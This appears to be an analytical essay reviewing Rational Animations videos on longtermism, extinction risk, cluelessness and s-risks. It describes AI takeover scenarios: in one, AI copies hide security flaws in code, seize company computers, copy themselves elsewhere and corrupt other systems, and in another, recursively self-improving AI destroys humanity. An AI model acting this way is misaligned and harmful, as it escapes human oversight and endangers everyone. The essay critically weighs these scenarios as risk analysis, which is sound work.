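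Karnofsky makes a more modest "call to vigilance". He argues that many actions could make things better or worse, so people should take the ones that look good on almost any view and put themselves in a position to do more when the time comes.

Another viewer lost track of the original point halfway through and thought the material should have been at least three shorter videos.

### How the videos treat AI

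Rational Animations has not always ranked AI as the greatest risk. In the 2021 video *An animated introduction to longtermism*, Robert Miles gives a total extinction risk but names no leading cause. In its description of the July 2022 video, Rational Animations says that AI poses "most of the risk" in the coming period of change. Barnett does little to support this claim in the script, which covers when AI might arrive in detail but could leave viewers with very little idea of why it might kill everyone. On that question, Barnett only briefly compares humanity's possible fate with what human development did to other animals and warns that AI might not share human values.

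The next video, released in August 2022, bases its argument mainly on decarbonization and pandemics. *S-risks*, released in 2024, uses computer programs that suffer, factory farming and war to show how the future could contain terrible suffering.

By 2025, extinction by AI was the main subject. The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI extrapolates from the progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and the chatbots of 2025. In its scenario, progress speeds up once AI can design better AI without human help, and eventually produces systems far more capable than all of humanity together. These systems might destroy people without hating them, while using the Earth's resources for something else, as builders destroy an anthill in the way of a skyscraper. The script calls this the "default path" if companies keep building AI as they do now, and recommends slowing down or stopping until researchers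 can control the results.

The opening overstates how many experts expect AI to cause extinction. It quotes the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, followed by the question of why so many of them "expect this". Someone can sign that statement and still think extinction unlikely. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten.

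Another 2025 video describes one way a catastrophe could happen. A company trains a model called Omega, which is better than any human at everything a person can do on a computer. Because the company is racing its competitors, it immediately puts millions of copies to work on its own research. Some copies develop a hostile persona, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 when it began threatening users. These copies hide security flaws in the code they write, take over the company's computers, copy themselves elsewhere and corrupt other AI systems that already run banks, supply chains and perhaps weapons.

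Miles says that many things must go wrong for this to happen, and that a careful company might use trusted AI to catch the flaws. The story is most detailed about how humans lose control and includes almost nothing about how everyone then dies, so it supports a claim about takeover better than one about extinction.

None of the videos ranks the risks numerically, and the July 2022 script and the two 2025 scripts don't give any probability of extinction from AI. Ord's *The Precipice* is the obvious place to look for how much more dangerous AI is than nuclear war or a pandemic.

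### Ord's estimates

Ord's figures are for an existential catastrophe within 100 years of 2020. In the 2024 talk, he reviewed four of the risks and said which way each had moved.

| Risk | Estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | Not reviewed |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology and lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 | Not reviewed |
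| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not reviewed |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not reviewed |
| All other natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | Not reviewed |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 18%, close to Ord's total of one in six. AI accounts for slightly more than half of the sum of the individual risks. Ord considers it three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

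Ord explained the AI figure on a podcast by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. There was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 2026 forecasts are relevant to the first number. If AI that surpasses humans is almost certain to arrive this century, the same reasoning gives nearly 20%, unless the second number has fallen.

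Estimates of natural risks are low because humanity has survived those risks for so long, but engineered pandemics have no such record. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the main difference is intent. Natural diseases evolve to spread and kill their hosts only when that helps, while somebody designing a weapon might aim to kill as many people as possible. Ord also said that not much of the danger came from research that makes existing diseases worse in order to study them. In 2024, however, Ord recalled worrying about this research more than most other sources of danger while writing the book.

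In 2024 Ord explained how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded his original estimates heavily and thought none had moved far. Climate risk fell because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario, and because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential danger had been in the extreme cases. Nuclear risk rose because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the US and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the field's funding was pulling out. For pandemics, Ord weighed faster vaccines against weak public institutions and the possibility that chatbots would help people make biological weapons.

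Ord thought that competition between the largest companies had increased the risk from AI and that government attention had reduced it. The shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, they aren't inherently agents, and Ord thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote the text. The last two reasons for comfort now look weaker, because companies have built agents out of language models and forecasters in 2026 are asking how soon AI will surpass the best researchers.

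Critics have mostly objected to the precision of the numbers. Ord wrote that each could "easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought that a factor of 10 to 50 might be more realistic. Ord's estimate for AI is one in ten, which can't be multiplied by 50, so a factor that large could only lower the risk, to one in 500. In the book, Ord already asks readers not to treat the estimates as objective or precise, and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. A commenter noted that rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most about 3.2, so Ord's two statements amount to the same thing. This explains the factor of three but doesn't show that anyone can estimate these risks that precisely.

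MichaelA also pointed out that the term "unaligned AI" is vague. Ord focuses on a system that seizes control, but also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse by people. If his one-in-ten estimate leaves out those two, his total for AI should be higher.

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, challenges Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics and argues that the exact size of the risks matters. Even much smaller risks would deserve more attention than they get, but Ord also claims that the present danger is uniquely high and can't last. Ord accepted much of this on the podcast, saying that a 1% risk would still make a strong case for action but that the dangerous period could then last a very long time. At 1% per century, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next ten centuries, compared with 16% at one in six. The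 lower risk would still leave plenty of reason to work on AI safety, but much less reason to think that this century will decide humanity's future.

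## Two videos on improving the far future

Even if this century is unusually important, people may not be able to tell which actions will help. The most-liked comment under the 2021 introduction argued that the world is too chaotic for anyone to know what an action will do in a million years. Rational Animations replied in August 2022 with "Can we make the future a million years from now go better?", its video for the launch of William MacAskill's book.

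MacAskill bases longtermism on three claims: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Writer concedes that the first two have no practical importance without the third, and spends nearly all of the script on the third.

It does give one figure for the second claim. Writer says that if humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, future generations will outnumber ours by a thousand to one. This looks about ten times too low, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, and the remaining 800,000 would fit 10,000 lifetimes of 80 years.

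### Precedents

Writer's first argument for the third claim is that people have aimed at the distant future before and succeeded to varying degrees. Thucydides meant his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, and people still read it 2,400 years later. Shakespeare promised to preserve a young man's memory in a sonnet, which survived, though scholars still don't know who the man was. John Adams expected American institutions to last for thousands of years, and it is too early to know whether they will.

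Benjamin Franklin's bequest is the most useful case because its growth is documented. A French mathematician joked that Franklin should invest money for 500 years and let the interest pay for social projects. Franklin liked the idea, and in 1790 he set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with three-quarters to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

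A viewer on LessWrong called these examples cherry-picked and said that five minutes' thought would produce equally good cases of good intentions ending in disaster. The viewer also objected that Writer compares each act with an imaginary world in which nobody acted, and that we have no idea how that world would have developed. I think both objections are right. A list of successes shows that lasting influence is possible, but not how often attempts at it succeed. And if the mathematician had kept quiet, Franklin's £2,000 would still have existed in 1790 and could have been put to another use.

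The two funds are also a small natural experiment, since they started with the same sum on the same terms and one ended up more than twice as large as the other. Franklin could predict that there would be money in 1990, but not how much, and he could predict even less about what good it would do. He was also looking only two centuries ahead, which is a five-thousandth of a million years.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds few historical examples of people predicting the effects of their actions even centuries ahead. Founders of family fortunes may be an exception, and Franklin's funds resemble those fortunes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell most of the way to chance within five years.

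### Decarbonization and cluelessness

The second argument is that some actions look good in almost any future. MacAskill's example is replacing fossil fuels with cleaner energy. This has immediate benefits because it reduces air pollution, which causes 3.6 million premature deaths a year. Clean energy research also guards against technological stagnation. And if a catastrophe destroyed most of civilization, the survivors could rebuild industry more easily with some coal and oil still in the ground.

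Writer concludes that an act is good if the futures in which it helps vastly outnumber those in which it harms. That rule ignores the size of the effects. An act that does one unit of good in 99% of futures and 1,000 units of harm in the other 1% has an expected value of about −9. Decarbonization may well pass a stricter test that includes the size of the effects, but counting futures isn't enough to show that it does.

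Hilary Greaves's work offers a better answer to the most-liked comment. *Cluelessness* starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Like any small act, this changes which children are born, and so everything those children ever do. The effects don't fade or cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. After a million steps of equal size, it is typically around a thousand steps away. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than not helping.

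But this doesn't affect the *expected* value of helping. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her is equally likely to. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. So chaos alone is no reason to stop comparing acts by their foreseeable effects.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

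Decarbonization has the same problem, because preventing early deaths also changes the population. Faster technological progress might protect us from stagnation, but it might also bring forward the dangerous technologies that Rational Animations warned about a month earlier. Writer finds it hard to see how decarbonization could turn out badly, but that may only be because the script includes little analysis of possible harms.

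Greaves suggests that a clueless person might hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. If some of these favor one act and some favor the other, a lenient rule permits both acts, while a strict rule permits neither. Greaves also allows that the skeptics may be right, and that a rational person simply settles on some probabilities and acts on them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases doesn't hold and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

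Either way, complex cluelessness isn't a reason to prefer charities that help people now. Greaves's main example *is* a charity that helps people now.

### A ball that is still rolling

Writer's third argument is that we live at an unusually good time to influence the future. As Karnofsky had argued, physical limits mean the economy can't keep growing at its present pace for 10,000 years. Our present contact with one another must be temporary too. For more than 50,000 years, people on different continents couldn't communicate, and if humanity spreads to distant groups of galaxies, the expansion of space will eventually cut them off from each other permanently.

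MacAskill compares civilization to a giant ball rolling over rugged ground. While it is moving, a small push can change which valley it ends up in.

This supports the claim that our acts could matter a great deal, but not that we can predict how. As the commenter pointed out, if tiny pushes change where the ball stops, it is very hard to tell where a particular push will send it. The argument also fits poorly with the first one, since Franklin's plan worked because banks, cities and contracts stayed fairly stable for 200 years.

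MacAskill has since filled in some of the missing steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which describes how AGI could make a political system permanent. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. Death has so far limited how long any ruler's values last, but digital minds need not die, and people who can design the next generation can also choose its values.

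He expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value (measured as variance) to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These mechanisms are much better evidence for lasting effects than Shakespeare's sonnet. They are less useful for deciding which constitution we should want, though we need little foresight to prefer an amendable constitution over a permanent dictatorship.

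### How long effects last

Tarsney quantifies the commenter's doubt. A donor has $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk. The health grant saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The existential-risk grant slightly raises the chance that civilization still exists in 1,000 years, when Tarsney's "far future" begins.

To estimate how slightly, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by

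0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is deliberately pessimistic, since early work on a neglected problem should achieve more than average.

The benefit then lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might survive this millennium and die out in the next, or it might die out now and another intelligent species might take its place. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the grant's expected value is

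2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ *V*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *V*(*t*) is the value of having a civilization at time *t*. In one version, humanity stays on Earth and *V* is constant. In the other, it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, so *V* grows roughly with the cube of time. The table shows how many times as valuable as the health grant the risk grant is.

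| Rate of events that end the benefit | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million per year | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the risk grant is better if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about one event in 7,400 years. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 13 times that rate, so the health grant would be better if the danger continued at its present level forever. If only Ord's natural risks remained, at one in a million per year, the risk grant would be better by a wide margin. The comparison therefore depends on whether the danger will pass, which is the question David Thorstad raises.

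If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below 0.000000012 per year, and natural risks alone are about 80 times that limit. But this result depends heavily on the pessimistic starting point. If $1 million could cut the risk by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as today, the limit would rise to 0.006, well above even Ord's present rate.

Tarsney doesn't think we should pick one value of *r*. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or less. Those possibilities alone make the risk grant 47 times as good as the health grant. So longtermism survives the objection, but perhaps only for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Tarsney thinks most of the risk grant's advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability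 of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

The model weakens the case for several of the video's examples. A benefit lasts only if nobody undoes it and nobody would have achieved it later anyway. Preventing extinction does well on both conditions, but Tarsney suspects that changing values and institutions does not. Decarbonization is a mixed case. Somebody would probably have developed clean energy eventually, whereas coal burned now is gone for good. But coal left in the ground will help the survivors of a future collapse only if every generation before them leaves it there too.

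If humans went extinct, though, another civilization might take our place. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization on Earth at more than 50%, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region of space at around 50%. If their civilizations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

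### Fates worse than extinction

Whether humanity's survival is good depends on what the future is like. Allen Liu addressed this question in "S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction", a winning entry in Rational Animations' scriptwriting contest. The channel released the video in May 2024.

Liu and Writer begin with a grid that Nick Bostrom uses to classify risks by scope (how many are affected) and severity (how badly). A fatal car crash has narrow scope and high severity. The loss of a famous painting in a fire has wide scope and low severity, because millions of people miss seeing it but few are much worse off. Human extinction has wide scope and high severity. An s-risk ranks even higher on both, because it could involve more beings than would otherwise exist and make their lives worse than not existing.

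In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to the future suffering we should expect and could do something about. An s-risk needn't be an existential risk. If 10³⁵ happy beings shared the universe with 10²⁵ miserable ones, the suffering would be astronomical, but only one being in 10 billion would be miserable and humanity would have kept most of its potential.

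Liu's examples are galaxies under warring tyrants, factory farming on countless planets, and a sentient program that suffers on billions of computers and can't tell anyone. He gives four reasons to take such outcomes seriously:

- If humanity expands into space or creates digital minds, there could be trillions of times as many beings able to suffer.
- Technology increases the power to do harm as well as good, as nuclear weapons and factory farms have shown.
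- Suffering can come about without anyone wanting it, through neglect, conflict or the pursuit of some other goal. Factory farms exist to produce meat, not pain.
- People can lower the odds now, by extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, keeping malevolent people out of power and strengthening norms that favor peace.

The first two reasons are about how bad things could get, and the third explains how they might get that way. None of them gives a probability. Althaus and Gloor argue that many unlikely scenarios can add up. Twenty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one happens. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is only one in 50,000.

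### The lottery

Althaus and Gloor compare the future to a lottery. Reducing the risk of extinction is like buying more tickets, which is worthwhile only if the average ticket is good. Suppose that 90% of the futures in which humanity survives are worth +10 and 10% are worth −100, with extinction at zero. The average is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, raising it to 90% makes things slightly worse, from −0.8 to −0.9. Now halve the share of bad futures:

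0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5

The same increase in the chance of survival now adds 0.45. Halving the bad share adds far more, raising the total from −0.8 to +3.6 when the chance of survival is 80%.

I chose those numbers to make the point. Liu leaves out that Althaus and Gloor are more optimistic. They think expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by a lot, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them. They also warn that the *typical* future is less likely to be good than the average one, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain a huge amount of it.

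Their conclusion depends on what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If 1% of futures are worth −100 and the rest are worth +10, the average is +8.9. Someone who gives suffering four times as much weight gets +5.9, and someone who gives it ten times as much gets −0.1. These two people agree about how likely each future is but disagree about whether survival is good. Liu says only that the right amount of attention depends on personal ethics, which hides how much of the argument depends on the exchange rate.

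### What the script answers

Liu and Writer anticipate several objections. They respond to the objection that s-risks sound too much like science fiction by pointing out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914. They also respond to the objection that the odds are too low, noting that we wear seatbelts even though the yearly risk of dying in a car accident is about one in 10,000. But we have good evidence that seatbelts work, and there is no comparable evidence for any way of preventing a galactic dictatorship.

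They also consider someone who thinks that even a life full of suffering is better than none. Such a person should still want to free one galaxy from misery in an otherwise happy universe, and this example shows that extinction isn't the only alternative to an s-risk. It is a good reply, and it gives people who want a big future a reason to care about s-risks too.

It doesn't answer a viewer who asked whether extinction would be desirable if it prevented an s-risk. In the first lottery above, it would be. Other viewers replied that many acts that make extinction more likely also make terrible futures more likely, and that working to reduce s-risks directly would do more good. Althaus and Gloor add that people who fear the future should cooperate with people who are hopeful about it. These are strong practical reasons not to pursue extinction, but the average outcome in that lottery is still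 negative. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) similarly points out that ordinary work on survival raises the chance of a long miserable future as well as a long happy one.

Viewers also argued about whether factory farming is already an s-risk. One thought it isn't, because a century of factory farming probably doesn't exceed the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, though a billion years of it might. Another was surprised that Liu never mentions conflict between advanced AI systems, a priority of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The omission matters because Althaus and Gloor describe how such a conflict could lead to deliberate suffering, because one side might threaten to cause it in order to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent.

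The strongest challenge to Liu's fourth reason came later, from inside the field. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) announced that he was stepping down as the center's executive director because he had come to believe we are clueless about whether work on s-risks reduces suffering or increases it. This is what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. The center's conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors kept the mission while acknowledging that the low probability of these outcomes makes it hard to find reliable ways to prevent them.

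### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill now puts more weight on the quality of the future than most longtermists do. His essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), with some essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse, is about turning good futures into great ones. It treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he supposes an 80% chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, and a surviving future that is only 10% as good as the best we could achieve. Removing all the risk would add

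0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

which is 36 times as much. Even raising the quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

But nobody can do either of those things completely, so the comparison shows how much there is to gain, not what a donor should fund. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, which makes it hard to assess the 10% or say how far short of those futures we will fall.

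He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make the big decisions carefully. Steps toward it might include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it correctable, and settling early who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds have.

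Some of this would reduce s-risks too, but MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally the higher priority. He would give suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, but thinks missed opportunities will be more common than disasters of suffering. He also cites the change of leadership at the Center on Long-Term Risk as a sign that s-risks are hard to reduce. That argument could count against his own program, since Clifton thought it plausible that we are also clueless about improving the future's total welfare.
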